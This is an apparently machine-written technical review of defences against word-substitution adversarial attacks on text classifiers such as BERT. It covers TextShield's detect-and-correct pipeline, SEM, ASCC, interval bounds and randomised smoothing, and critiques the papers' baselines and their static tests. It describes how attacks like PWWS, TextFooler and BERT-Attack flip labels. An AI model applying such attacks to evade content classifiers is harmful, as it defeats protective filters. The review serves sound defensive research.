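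Each of the later figures comes from a team promoting its own method, which had little reason to work on getting good results from another. The earlier figures for FGWS and ADFAR come from the teams that invented them, which had an incentive to make them perform well. Until a neutral team tests all of these methods under the same conditions, the true values could lie anywhere between the two sets of figures, or lower still against stronger attacks.

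Yang and Li left TextShield out of their comparison because they could hardly reproduce its results. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues could not run the code for DISP.

### Masking as a repair

*RTD-Guard* (2026) presents its method as a detector, but the masked text it produces can also serve as a repair. In all three of the paper's examples, the classifier returns to the correct topic after RTD-Guard masks five suspicious tokens. Two of the examples are the items about a fraud squad chief and Olympic cycling. The third reported that a man named Schröder had adopted a Russian orphan called Victoria. An attack changed "adopts" to "enact" and "Victoria" to "Clockwork", and the classifier switched its label from world news to science and technology, with a probability of 0.72. After RTD-Guard masked half of "enact", all of "Clockwork" and two punctuation marks, the classifier labelled the item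 world news with a probability of 0.99.

*RTD-Guard* returns only a flag and discards this second label. A defender could return the label instead without querying the classifier again, because the detector has already queried it with the masked text. The paper does not report how often that label is correct, and three chosen examples are not enough to tell.

The detection scores do not measure whether masking corrects the label, because RTD-Guard flags a text when the probability of its label shifts by more than 0.3. If masking lowers the probability of a wrong label from 0.99 to 0.65, RTD-Guard correctly flags the attack, but the masked text still has the wrong label. The same rule makes false alarms less harmful. If masking lowers the probability of a benign text's correct label from 0.99 to 0.65, RTD-Guard flags the text but the label stays correct, whereas switching to the other label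 would introduce an error.

Short texts would be the hardest to repair this way. Masking five words removes little from a 200-word review but could remove every opinion from a ten-word one. The classifier would then have no opinions on which to base its prediction, even if the detector had found every altered word.

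## How TextShield corrects a flagged sentence

TextShield repairs a flagged sentence by replacing its most salient words with common synonyms, then runs the victim classifier again. Synonyms may preserve some of the meaning that masking the words would remove, which matters most in short texts. The rule for choosing the words has a single setting, which the paper's appendix describes backwards. When TextShield mislabels an attacked sentence, the detector has usually flagged it correctly and the repair has failed.

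### One sentence through the pipeline

An incoming sentence X goes through these steps:

1. The victim classifier gives X a label y.
2. The detector decides from the saliency of the words whether X is adversarial.
3. If the detector does not flag X, TextShield returns y.
4. If it does, the corrector replaces the suspect words to produce X′, and TextShield returns the victim classifier's label for X′.

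The new label can be the same as y, so a benign sentence that the detector flags by mistake can keep its correct label. The corrector makes only one attempt. It does not run the detector on X′, and it does not try other words if the label is still wrong.

To choose the suspect words, the corrector uses only the vanilla gradient, which the detector has already computed. Let R(w) be the importance score (AWI) of word w for label y, and let R_max and R_min be the largest and smallest scores. A word is a suspect if

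R(w) > β × (R_max − R_min) + R_min.

The setting β determines how far up the range a word's score must be for the word to count as suspect. The corrector then replaces each suspect word with its most frequent synonym. Shen and colleagues take the synonyms from NLTK, a Python language-processing toolkit that usually gets them from WordNet.

Suppose an attacker changes "such a smart sweet romantic comedy" to "such a impertinent odoriferous romantic comedy", and the classifier's label flips from positive to negative. The sentence is adapted from the PWWS example, and the scores below are invented for illustration.

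| such | a | impertinent | odoriferous | romantic | comedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

With β at 0.4, the threshold is

0.4 × (0.31 − 0.02) + 0.02 = 0.136,

so "impertinent" and "odoriferous" are suspects. When FGWS repaired the original PWWS example, "smart" and "sweet" were the most frequent candidates for these two words. TextShield would probably choose them too, which would restore the benign sentence.

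The threshold depends on the other scores in the sentence. If "impertinent" scored 0.90, the threshold would rise to 0.372 and the corrector would leave "odoriferous" in place. If the scores were spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.12, the corrector would replace about 60% of the words, although none scores much higher than the rest.

The rule is also ambiguous when there are more than two labels. Shen and colleagues define R_max and R_min over the whole matrix of scores, with a column for each label. The columns are identical when there are two labels, but on AG News the largest score could belong to a topic the classifier did not predict. If that score were 0.80 in the example, the threshold would be 0.332 and there would be no suspects. The sentence would go back to the classifier unchanged and receive the same label.

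### The setting β

According to the appendix, only the most important word is a suspect when β is 0, and every word is a suspect when β is 1. The formula gives almost the opposite result. With β at 0, the threshold in the example is 0.02, so every word except "such" is a suspect. With β at 1, the threshold is the maximum score, 0.31, so no word can exceed it and there are no suspects. TextShield would then return the victim classifier's original label for every sentence.

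The description in the appendix would fit a rule that counts down from the top:

R(w) ≥ R_max − β × (R_max − R_min).

With β at 0.4, this gives a threshold of 0.194 and selects the same two words. A word that scored 0.15 would be a suspect only under the printed formula.

Shen and colleagues found that a β of 0.4 worked best and that accuracy fell most when β was large. This fits the printed formula slightly better than the other rule, because under the formula a large β would leave the attacker's words in place. Under the other rule, a large β would replace most of the sentence, which would not necessarily lower accuracy much. RS&V also replaces most of the eligible words and still recovers most labels, though it combines 25 copies.

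Shen and colleagues tested β with three classifiers, but only on AG News, so the best value for film reviews could be different. They do not mention a separate validation set for choosing β, so their value may suit the test sentences slightly better than new ones.

### Saliency compared with simpler rules

To test whether saliency is a good way to choose the words, Shen and colleagues replaced it with simpler rules and kept the rest of the corrector. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy on adversarial sentences each rule lost compared with saliency.

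| Words replaced | TextFooler | PWWS | GA | IGA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 14.9 | 13.2 | 16.4 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| Nouns | 12.8 | 10.4 | 9.0 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| Rare words | 8.9 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| Nouns and verbs | 6.7 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

Saliency did better in all 16 comparisons, by 5.8 to 16.4 points. Shen and colleagues do not say which classifier and dataset they used. If the texts were film reviews, leaving out adjectives would have been a serious handicap, since attackers often change words such as "worst" and "smart".

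The comparison lacks a rule that replaces the same number of words at random. Such a rule would show how much of TextShield's success depends on which words it replaces. Replacing nouns and verbs together worked better than replacing either alone, so part of the benefit may come from changing more words. In ADFAR, random replacement provided most of the protection.

Shen and colleagues also tuned β for the simpler rules, but they don't explain what it does when words are chosen for replacement by their part of speech. If β still limited the replacements to salient nouns or verbs, these rules used saliency too.

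The rare-word rule lost more accuracy under PWWS than under any other attack. This is surprising because FGWS also relies on rare words and often did well against PWWS.

### Running time

Correcting a batch of eight sentences and running BERT on them again took 20 to 30 milliseconds on one graphics card, about as long as running BERT alone. Detection brought the total to 80 to 90 milliseconds, roughly three to four times BERT's own time. Unflagged sentences skip correction, so detection would usually be the only added step for a service that receives mostly benign text.

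Other papers suggest that detection may take longer than this. *RTD-Guard* reports that GradMask took 168.3 seconds on 2,444 news items, or 69 milliseconds per item, on the same model of graphics card. GradMask needs only one gradient per text. TextShield uses four saliency methods, yet its 60 milliseconds per batch comes to 7.5 milliseconds per sentence. Batching probably explains part of the difference.

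Tuck and Verma also found that their rebuilt version of TextShield's detector was slow, taking 111 to 233 seconds depending on the dataset, compared with 51 to 86 seconds for a detector that measures how sharply the classifier's loss rises around a text.

### Missed attacks and failed repairs

An attacked sentence can get the wrong label because the detector missed it or because the correction failed. Shen and colleagues report the accuracy of the whole pipeline, but readers can estimate how often each error occurs by combining that accuracy with the detector's recall.

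On AG News under TextFooler, BERT's accuracy is 45.5% without a defence and 89.5% with TextShield, and the detector's recall is 96.6%. Let r be the share of flagged sentences that end up with the correct label, and m the share of missed sentences that BERT labels correctly anyway. Then

0.895 = 0.966 × r + 0.034 × m.

If BERT is right about the missed sentences as often as it is about attacked sentences in general, m is 0.455 and r is 91.0%. r is 92.7% if BERT is wrong about all the missed sentences and 89.1% if it is right about all of them.

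With the middle estimate, the detector would miss 34 of every 1,000 attacked news items, and about 19 of these would have the wrong label. Of the 966 flagged items, about 86 would still have the wrong label after repair. Failed repairs would therefore cause about four fifths of the errors, and they would cause two thirds even if every missed item had the wrong label. Perfect repair would raise accuracy to 98.1%, compared with 91.0% for a perfect detector. In DISP, by contrast, missed alterations did more damage than poor replacements.

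The estimate for r still flatters the corrector because it counts sentences that BERT had already labelled correctly. A stricter measure looks only at the 54.5% of sentences that BERT mislabelled after the attack. Suppose the detector flags 96.6% of these, and no sentence that already had the correct label loses it. The share of flagged wrong labels that the corrector puts right is then

(0.895 − 0.455) / (0.545 × 0.966) = 83.6%.

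If the repair makes some correct labels wrong, it must fix more of the wrong ones to reach the same accuracy. So the true share is at least 83.6%, if the recall figure holds for these sentences. The table gives both estimates for BERT, with m set to BERT's accuracy under each attack.

| Dataset and attack | Detector's recall | Flagged sentences with the correct label after repair | Flagged wrong labels put right, at least |
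|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, GA | 91.4% | 93% | 83% |
| AG News, IGA | 90.4% | 93% | 78% |
| AG News, PWWS | 93.4% | 92% | 74% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 96.6% | 91% | 84% |
| IMDB, GA | 92.1% | 95% | 91% |
| IMDB, IGA | 93.2% | 93% | 91% |
| IMDB, PWWS | 90.8% | 93% | 89% |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 98.0% | 88% | 83% |

The two estimates differ most for PWWS on AG News, because BERT labels 68.0% of those sentences correctly without any help.

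BERT's ordinary mistakes could explain some of the failures. It mislabels 5.4% of benign AG News items, and it would still mislabel those items if TextShield restored them perfectly after an attack. But the attacked sentences may include few such cases. On IMDB, TextShield correctly labelled 90.5% of the reviews attacked with GA, compared with 88.3% of benign reviews. The most likely explanation is that BERT had labelled most of the attacked reviews correctly before the attack.

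All these estimates assume that the detector's recall, which comes from a separate test, also applies to the sentences in the pipeline test. This assumption probably fails for WDR, because Shen and colleagues took its recall from another paper. With the same corrector, WDR reaches only 83.5% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, although its listed recall of 97.0% is slightly higher than TextShield's. If that recall did apply, the first formula would imply that the corrector succeeds on only 85% of the sentences WDR flags.

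A corrector can restore the correct label without restoring the original word, and Shen and colleagues do not report how often TextShield recovers that word. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that its corrector restored 67.0% of misspelt words in prompts to language models. Misspellings should be easier to reverse than synonym substitutions, because they keep most of the original letters.

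### How repair fails

The corrector may replace the wrong words. GradMask's gradient ranking often missed altered words, and TextShield's selection rule relies on similar gradients. The corrector also cannot select a word beyond the detector's cutoff of 128 tokens.

Replacing too many words can also do harm. Nguyen-Son and colleagues report in their CHECKHARD paper that 49.7% of the adversarial sentences they made from SST-2 contain only one altered word. If the corrector replaces two words in such a sentence, at least one of them was unaltered. They criticise DISP and FGWS for changing many unaltered words, and the same objection applies to TextShield.

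Even when the corrector selects the right word to replace, its synonym list may not contain the original. PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, where synonymy works in both directions, so the original word should normally be in the list. The other three attacks in the main tests use word embeddings. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked up the 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings for words that TextFooler had changed in AG News. On average, only 1.2 of the 30 were WordNet synonyms of the original word, and another 1.6 were different forms of it. Most were neither, so a substitute's WordNet synonyms would often not include the original word.

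Restoring the exact word does not seem essential. If it were, the corrector should do best against PWWS, but the table shows no such advantage. In an example from Nguyen-Son and colleagues, PWWS changed "A warm, funny, engaging film" to "A warm, laughable, charter film", which a convolutional network mislabelled. The network labelled the sentence correctly when "engage" or "pursue" replaced "charter", although neither word makes sense there, which suggests that removing "charter" was enough.

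BERT-Attack may be harder to undo, since Chiang and Lee found that fewer than one in 30 of the substitutes BERT proposes are WordNet synonyms. TextShield raised accuracy on AG News under this attack from 9.6% to 63.0%, correcting about 59% of the wrong labels, compared with 81% under TextFooler, even though its detector was trained on BERT-Attack's own sentences. Shen and colleagues do not report the detector's recall for this attack, so the lower correction rate could come from missed attacks as well as poor repairs.

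The most frequent synonym can also have the wrong sense. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS combines the lists, and Shen and colleagues don't mention separating them. In Chiang and Lee's example, "I highly recommend it", the synonym "commend" fits this sense of "recommend", but the combined list also includes "urge" and "advocate", which belong to another sense. In 4,140 adversarial news items from PWWS, Chiang and Lee found that 75.4% of the 26,600 substitutions had the wrong sense and 20.2% had the right one. They identified the senses automatically, so these shares are approximate.

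Combining a word's senses helps a corrector, however, because if an attacker has replaced a word using the wrong sense, undoing the change requires that same sense. A corrector that matched senses to context would probably not offer "smart" for "impertinent" or "sweet" for "odoriferous" in a sentence about a romantic comedy, so it would fail to restore the sentence.

Choosing the most frequent synonym also assumes that the attacker replaced a common word with a rarer one. But Moon and colleagues found that attacks can succeed using only frequent words, in which case the original word may not be the most frequent candidate. Unlike FGWS, TextShield can even replace a common word with a rarer one, because it does not compare their frequencies.

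The corrector also changes benign sentences that the detector flags by mistake. If β is below 1 and the largest score belongs to the predicted label, at least one word is always a suspect. In a benign review, the suspects are likely to include the words that express the writer's opinion. If "urge" were the most frequent candidate, "I highly recommend it" would become "I highly urge it".

TextShield lowers BERT's accuracy on benign text from 92.3% to 88.3% on IMDB, but only from 94.6% to 94.0% on AG News. The detector wrongly flags an estimated 5% to 9% of benign IMDB reviews and 5% to 11% of benign AG News items, so the net loss in accuracy equals 43% to 82% of the false alarms on IMDB, but only 6% to 11% on AG News. Many words in a news item usually indicate its topic, so replacing a few rarely changes the label, whereas a reviewer's verdict can depend on a few adjectives, the words the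 corrector is most likely to replace.

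## Detect-and-correct compared with robust training and certification

TextShield leaves the victim classifier unchanged, but it raises some false alarms and some of its corrections fail. Robust training and certification methods instead change how the classifier responds to words, so that word swaps have less effect. These methods don't need to detect adversarial sentences, and some can prove that no permitted swap will change the label. Shen and colleagues compared TextShield with three of these methods and report that it did best in nearly every test. But some of their baseline figures are wrong, and they probably attacked TextShield less directly than the other methods.

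### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial sentences with their correct labels. In the simplest version, the defender attacks a trained classifier once, adds the resulting adversarial sentences to the training data and trains again. Wang and colleagues did this with PWWS, adding adversarial sentences equal to about 10% of the training set. When they attacked the retrained classifiers with PWWS, accuracy under attack on IMDB had risen only from 4.4% to 5.3% for a convolutional network and from 40.7% to 52.2% for BERT.

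The gain is small because retraining removes the errors that the last attack found, but a new search finds others. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* that a classifier needs fresh adversarial sentences throughout training, made against its current weights. Most attacks are far too slow for this. For example, IGA took 47,142 seconds, about 13 hours, to attack an LSTM with 200 news items.

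Their own attack took 29 seconds, because it uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap at once. If a word has embedding w, a synonym has embedding ŵ and J is the training loss, the estimated rise in the loss is

(ŵ − w) · ∂J/∂w.

The attack makes the swap with the highest estimate and repeats until the label changes. The defence built on it, ATFL, trains the classifier to minimise

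0.5 × J(X, y) + 0.5 × J(X\*, y) + 0.5 × ‖F(X) − F(X\*)‖,

where X\* is the adversarial version of X and F gives the logits. The last term penalises the classifier for treating the two versions differently. A convolutional network trained this way labelled 89.0% of 200 AG News items correctly before an attack and 88.0% under each of five attacks, so each attack cost it only two items. Without the last term, its accuracy under PWWS was 77.0%. Wang, Yang and colleagues did not test BERT.

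Other versions of adversarial training alter the embeddings directly and ignore the vocabulary. They look for the small change δ that raises the loss most, then train the classifier to withstand it:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f(X + δ; θ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here θ is the classifier's weights and ε limits the size of the change δ. The altered embeddings usually match no real word, but the defender needs no list of synonyms. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) found that the usual limit is too strict. With FreeLB, raising ε from 0.01 to 1 increased BERT's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler attacks from 30.5% to 45.8%, while benign accuracy fell by half a point. The paper's improved version, FreeLB++, removes the limit and takes more steps to find δ.

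None of these methods guarantees robustness to attacks the defender has not tried, but the classifiers they produce run as fast as ordinary ones.

### One code for all synonyms

The synonym encoding method (SEM) of Wang and colleagues tries to make swaps invisible. It builds a codebook in which synonyms share a code:

1. SEM goes through the dictionary from the most frequent word to the rarest.
2. For a word without a code, it looks up the synonyms, which are the ten nearest words within a distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted embeddings. If any of them has a code, the word takes the code of the nearest one. Otherwise the word becomes a new code.
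3. Any of its synonyms that still lack a code receive the same one.

The defender encodes the training texts, retrains the classifier on them, and then encodes every incoming text. If "horrific" and "terrible" share a code, the network receives identical input for both, so swapping one for the other cannot change the label. The encoder treats every text alike and does not decide which ones are attacks, so it cannot raise a false alarm, although *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes it as identifying attacks.

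SEM can make errors because synonyms do not fall into separate groups. Since "bright" is a synonym of both "smart" and "sunny", SEM would give all three words the same code, and the network could no longer distinguish a smart film from a sunny one. SEM can also give synonyms different codes. In a chain of four words, each a synonym only of its neighbours, this happens to the middle two if SEM encodes the two end words first. An attacker can then change the network's input by swapping one middle word for the other.

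Losing distinctions between words seems to do little harm to topic classification. When Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in AG News items with arbitrary ones, an ordinary convolutional network lost only 2.4 points of accuracy. SEM lowered BERT's benign accuracy from 94.6% to 94.1% on AG News and from 92.3% to 89.5% on IMDB, where the choice of adjective matters more.

The defended BERT had an accuracy of 89.3% on IMDB under each of three attacks, almost the same as without an attack. However, the test favored the defense because the attacks, as Wang and colleagues define them, draw on the same kind of synonym set as the encoder. Most swaps would therefore have stayed within a cluster.

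### Training on mixtures of synonyms

ASCC, or adversarial sparse convex combination, keeps words distinct and trains the classifier on bad combinations of them. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, represent everything an attacker might do to a word by mixtures of its synonyms' embeddings s₁, …, sₙ:

ŵ = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, with every aⱼ ≥ 0 and a₁ + … + aₙ = 1.

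These mixtures fill the smallest convex region that contains all the synonyms. Because the region has no gaps, ASCC can follow the gradient to the mixture that changes the classifier's output most. It then trains the classifier to give similar probabilities for the original text and that mixture.

A blend of 60% "terrible" and 40% "awful" is not a word, and training a classifier to resist too many such blends is wasteful. ASCC therefore adds a penalty that pushes the blend's weights towards a single synonym. In one test, removing the penalty lowered accuracy under the PWWS attack from 75.7% to 61.6%.

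On IMDB, ASCC raised an LSTM's accuracy from 1.0% to 79.0% under GA and from 0.2% to 77.1% under PWWS. It also trains word embeddings that are useful by themselves. A normally trained LSTM reached 73.4% under attack when it started from these embeddings, compared with 7.9% without them. ASCC does not prove robustness, since the gradient may miss the worst mixture. The defender also has to guess which synonyms an attacker will use.

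### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) can prove that no combination of permitted word swaps changes a label. It calculates lower and upper bounds for each number in the network, layer by layer, as *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) explains.

Suppose a and b measure how negative two words of a film review are. The attacker can choose synonyms that put a anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9 and b anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. The network computes

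h₁ = max(0, a + b − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, a − b)

score = 2h₁ − h₂,

and labels the review negative if the score is above 0.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| h₁ | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score | 0.5 | 2.2 |

The lowest possible score is above 0, so every version of the review is labelled negative. The calculation takes about as long as two ordinary runs of the network, whereas testing every version of a 200-word review with ten synonyms per word would take about 10²⁰⁸ runs.

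The bounds are safe but loose, because a score of 0.5 would require a to be 0.6 for h₁ and 0.9 for h₂ at the same time. The true minimum is 0.8. If the threshold for "negative" were a score above 0.6, no swap could change the label, but IBP could not prove this.

This slack accumulates from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for IBP on BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. IBP also starts from a larger region than ASCC. If a word and its only synonym have the embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), ASCC considers the line between them, while IBP considers the whole square. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) also starts from a tighter region, a simplex whose corners are the possible substitutions, and then propagates intervals.

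Defenders can train the network to keep the bounds narrow, but this is slow and lowers accuracy. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it reduced the benign accuracy of a convolutional network on IMDB from 88.7% to 78.6%, and that of an LSTM on Yahoo from 71.6% to 51.2%. The proof also covers only the synonyms on the defender's list. It shows that substituting them won't change the label, but not that the label is correct.

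### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can prove robustness for a large classifier without access to its internals. SAFER (2020) makes many copies of a text with random synonym substitutions and averages the classifier's outputs, much as RS&V does for detection. Two sentences that differ by one synonym produce largely overlapping sets of copies, so a single swap can change the average by only a limited amount. If the leading label is far enough ahead, no permitted set of swaps can change the prediction.

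RanMASK (2021) hides words instead of replacing them. Its proof depends on how many words the attacker changes and not on which substitutes the attacker chooses, so the defender needs no synonym list. Take a news item of d words, of which each copy keeps k, and an attacker who changes r words. The share of copies that contain at least one changed word is

1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 40 words, four of them kept and three changed, the share is 27.7%. All other copies are the same before and after the attack. If 80% of the copies voted for the original label, at least 52.3% still do, and the label is safe. With five changed words the share rises to 42.7%, and the guarantee is gone. A real system has to estimate the votes from a sample of copies, so its proof holds with high probability rather than certainty. Text-CRS, a later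 smoothing method, extends such proofs to inserted, deleted and reordered words.

Smoothing requires running the classifier on every copy of a text, and the classifier usually needs retraining to cope with altered text. In tests by Li, Xu and colleagues, each AG News item needed 100 copies and each IMDB review 16. RanMASK lowered BERT's benign accuracy on AG News from 94.5% to 91.7%. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER gained some robustness only by letting benign accuracy fall from 96% to 82%. It attributes this to chains of synonyms that connect unrelated words, which are also a problem for SEM.

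CISS, the method proposed in that paper, certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews, about seven points more than the next best method on each. TextShield's higher IMDB figures, 86.5% to 90.5%, describe four particular attacks, while CISS's figures cover every substitution from its stated set.

### TextShield's results

Shen and colleagues tested all 36 combinations of three classifiers (a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT), three datasets and four attacks. They describe each test set as 1,000 benign and 1,000 adversarial sentences. They ran FGWS and WDR with TextShield's corrector added. The table shows the results for BERT, with each benign accuracy followed by the range over the four attacks.

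| Defence | IMDB | AG News | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3%; 24.5–40.7% | 94.6%; 45.5–68.0% | 77.7%; 10.0–34.3% |
| FGWS with corrector | 88.7%; 78.0–80.9% | 93.5%; 79.3–85.0% | 75.8%; 57.6–59.5% |
| WDR with corrector | 88.5%; 81.5–82.5% | 93.0%; 82.5–86.5% | 76.5%; 60.6–62.4% |
| ASCC | 88.2%; 82.0–84.3% | 90.1%; 83.5–87.7% | 74.5%; 60.7–63.5% |
| SEM | 89.5%; 85.5–88.4% | 94.1%; 88.5% | 76.2%; 62.0–66.8% |
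| TextShield | 88.3%; 86.5–90.5% | 94.0%; 89.5–90.2% | 76.0%; 64.5–70.5% |

TextShield had the highest accuracy outright under attack in 33 of the 36 settings. The other three settings all used the convolutional network on Yahoo. There, TextShield tied with SEM at 63.0% under GA, scored 62.0% to SEM's 63.0% under TextFooler, and scored 59.0% under PWWS, behind SEM, ASCC and WDR. On benign text, SEM was slightly more accurate than TextShield with BERT on all three datasets.

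Detect-and-correct leads SEM by an average of 1.9 points across the 36 settings. With 1,000 sentences, an accuracy near 90% has a margin of error of about two points either way, so many of the individual wins could be chance, such as the 0.2-point lead for BERT on IMDB under PWWS. The average is more persuasive because nearly all the differences favor detect-and-correct.

The lead over WDR is larger, at 3.5 to 8.7 points for BERT. Both systems used the same corrector, so the gap should come from the detectors, even though their reported recalls under TextFooler are nearly equal.

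Shen and colleagues describe benign accuracy as an upper bound on accuracy under attack. TextShield's accuracy for BERT on IMDB exceeds this bound under three of the four attacks, probably because BERT had labelled most of the attacked reviews correctly before the attack.

BERT-Attack was harder for every defence:

| Dataset | None | FGWS with corrector | WDR with corrector | ASCC | SEM | TextShield |
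|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 9.6% | 46.7% | 52.4% | 60.2% | 59.6% | 63.0% |
| Yahoo | 6.0% | 40.2% | 50.1% | 58.9% | 60.3% | 64.2% |

On IMDB, TextShield scored 64.5% and ASCC 61.4%. TextShield's detector was trained on sentences from BERT-Attack itself, while ASCC and SEM do not need such sentences and presumably were not trained on them. A lead of three or four points is modest given that advantage.

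None of the BERT tests include IBP, because its bounds are too loose for that model. The comparison therefore has no certified defence for BERT, although SAFER had been available since 2020. It also leaves out adversarial training, both simple and in stronger forms such as ATFL and FreeLB++.

### Baselines from another paper

Many of the baseline figures appear to come from the SEM paper by Wang and colleagues rather than from new experiments. Of the 27 accuracies for undefended classifiers under GA, PWWS and GSA, 25 are identical to those in the SEM paper, if the IGA column, which appears to be mislabelled, is read as GSA. Many of the IBP and SEM figures also match. Wang and colleagues used 200 sentences per test, not 1,000, which would double the margin of error.

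Shen and colleagues seem to have swapped the IBP and SEM results for the convolutional network on AG News. Wang and colleagues originally reported 85.0% to 86.0% under attack for IBP and 80.0% to 80.5% for SEM. Wang, Yang and colleagues confirm that order, with 86.0% for IBP and 80.0% for SEM under GSA. With the order corrected, TextShield leads SEM by about seven points instead of less than two, and its closest rival is IBP.

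The SEM and IBP rows were probably also swapped on Yahoo, where TextShield had its only losses. The figures listed for IBP are exactly those that the SEM paper reports for SEM, including 52.6% under PWWS. With the rows corrected, TextShield would beat SEM under PWWS and lose to IBP, which scored 61.0%. In a later test by Wang, Yang and colleagues, SEM scored 59.0%, which would tie it with TextShield.

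The discrepancy in SEM's figures for BERT on IMDB matters more. Shen and colleagues list 87.5%, 88.4% and 87.3% for the three attacks, all below TextShield's 88.4%, 88.6% and 90.5%. The SEM paper reports 89.3% for each attack, which would put SEM ahead of TextShield on two of the three.

ASCC also scored higher when its creators tested it. For the convolutional network on IMDB, Dong, Ji and colleagues report 78.2% accuracy under GA and 76.2% under PWWS, while Shen and colleagues report 70.5% and 69.1% for ASCC. TextShield's scores, 75.0% and 74.2%, fall in between. The two pairs of ASCC figures could both be correct, because each team trained its own networks and ASCC can trade benign accuracy for robustness.

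### Which classifier the attacks targeted

Some tests let the attack query the defended system, as Gupta and colleagues did with ATINTER. Static tests, like the one Mozes and colleagues used for FGWS, use sentences made in advance against the undefended classifier. These are much easier to pass because nobody chose the sentences to fool the defence.

Shen and colleagues do not say whether their test was static, but their description suggests it was. They define the victim classifier as one trained on benign sentences, and they describe generating one adversarial set for each combination of classifier, attack and dataset. They mention no separate set for each defence and no attack that queried TextShield.

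The SEM paper, by contrast, attacked each model directly, with its defence in place. If the baseline figures come from that paper, the comparison is between TextShield's results on adversarial sentences generated in advance and SEM's and IBP's results under a new search for adversarial sentences.

Wang and colleagues also published static results, which show how much this can matter. The table gives their results for BERT on AG News under three attacks.

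| Defence | Attack on the defended BERT | Sentences made against the undefended BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Simple adversarial training | 71.5–78.0% | 94.0–95.5% |
| SEM | 88.5% | 90.0–90.5% |

TextShield scores 90.0% to 90.2% against the corresponding attacks. If these scores come from a static test, TextShield is level with SEM and about four points behind the simplest form of adversarial training. Any change to the classifier apparently defeats most sentences tailored to the old one. TextShield's result would be much more impressive if the attacks did query it, but nothing in the paper's description indicates that they did.

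### Defences tested on equal terms

Li, Xu and colleagues applied eleven defences to BERT and attacked each defended classifier directly under the same limits, a comparison that this field mostly lacks. An attack could use at most 50 synonyms per word, change at most 30% of an AG News item or 10% of an IMDB review, and make up to 50 queries per word of text. The defenders did not know the attacker's synonyms. The table shows benign accuracy followed by accuracy under TextFooler and BERT-Attack, measured on 1,000 texts.

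| Defence | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5%; 19.1%, 27.2% | 92.1%; 10.3%, 5.8% |
| Simple adversarial training | 94.4%; 38.6%, 42.9% | 91.9%; 19.0%, 7.4% |
| ASCC | 92.3%; 28.2%, 32.7% | 87.8%; 19.4%, 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3%; 31.8%, 39.3% | 91.5%; 39.5%, 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7%; 37.9%, 49.5% | 92.3%; 22.0%, 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1%; 51.5%, 41.8% | 93.2%; 45.3%, 39.9% |

FreeLB++ did best in three of the four attack columns and also improved benign accuracy, but Li, Xu and colleagues developed it, so their benchmark is an independent test only of the other defences. No defence kept more than about half of the texts correctly labelled.

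Shen and colleagues report that ASCC with BERT scores 82.0% on IMDB and 87.6% on AG News under TextFooler, but in this benchmark it scored 19.4% and 28.2%. The attacks were stronger here, since undefended BERT also scored lower, but that explains only part of the roughly 60-point difference. The rest fits the suspicion that Shen and colleagues used ready-made adversarial sentences instead of attacking ASCC directly. In their tests, TextShield scored only 4.5 and 1.9 points higher than ASCC, so its score might fall as steeply under direct attack.

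Defenses work much better when they know the attacker's synonyms. When Li, Xu and colleagues gave the defenders the same synonym set as TextFooler, accuracy on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. Papers that let attacker and defender share a synonym list, as the SEM paper seems to, report results under the condition that favors the defender.

The way a smoothing method combines its copies matters even more. SAFER scored 31.8% when it averaged the logits and 78.6% when each copy cast a vote. One swap seldom changes a copy's label, so with voting the attacker cannot tell which swaps are making progress. Li, Xu and colleagues doubt that this is real robustness and recommend averaging in tests. The difference between voting and averaging may be one reason why SAFER's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was 88.1% in Bao and colleagues' comparison with ADFAR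 and only 39.5% here.

The benchmark includes no system that repairs text. The nearest comparison is with ATINTER, which also faced direct attacks. On AG News under TextFooler, ATINTER reached 73.0% accuracy and FreeLB++ reached 51.5%, although ATINTER had trained on TextFooler's swaps and the two teams set different limits on the attack. The result still suggests that repair can compete with robust training on longer texts, even when the attacker searches against the repaired output.

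### Combining the approaches

Recent work combines these families. Chai and colleagues ask a large language model to reword a suspect post several ways without changing its meaning, then average the classifier's predictions over the original and the new versions. This resembles SAFER, but the rewording is not limited to synonyms, so it can also undo misspellings and rearranged sentences. They prove a lower bound on the probability of a correct prediction, which rises with the number of versions. The proof assumes that the rewording preserves the meaning and that the classifier is usually right about ordinary text, so the bound is a weaker guarantee than a certificate for a particular input.

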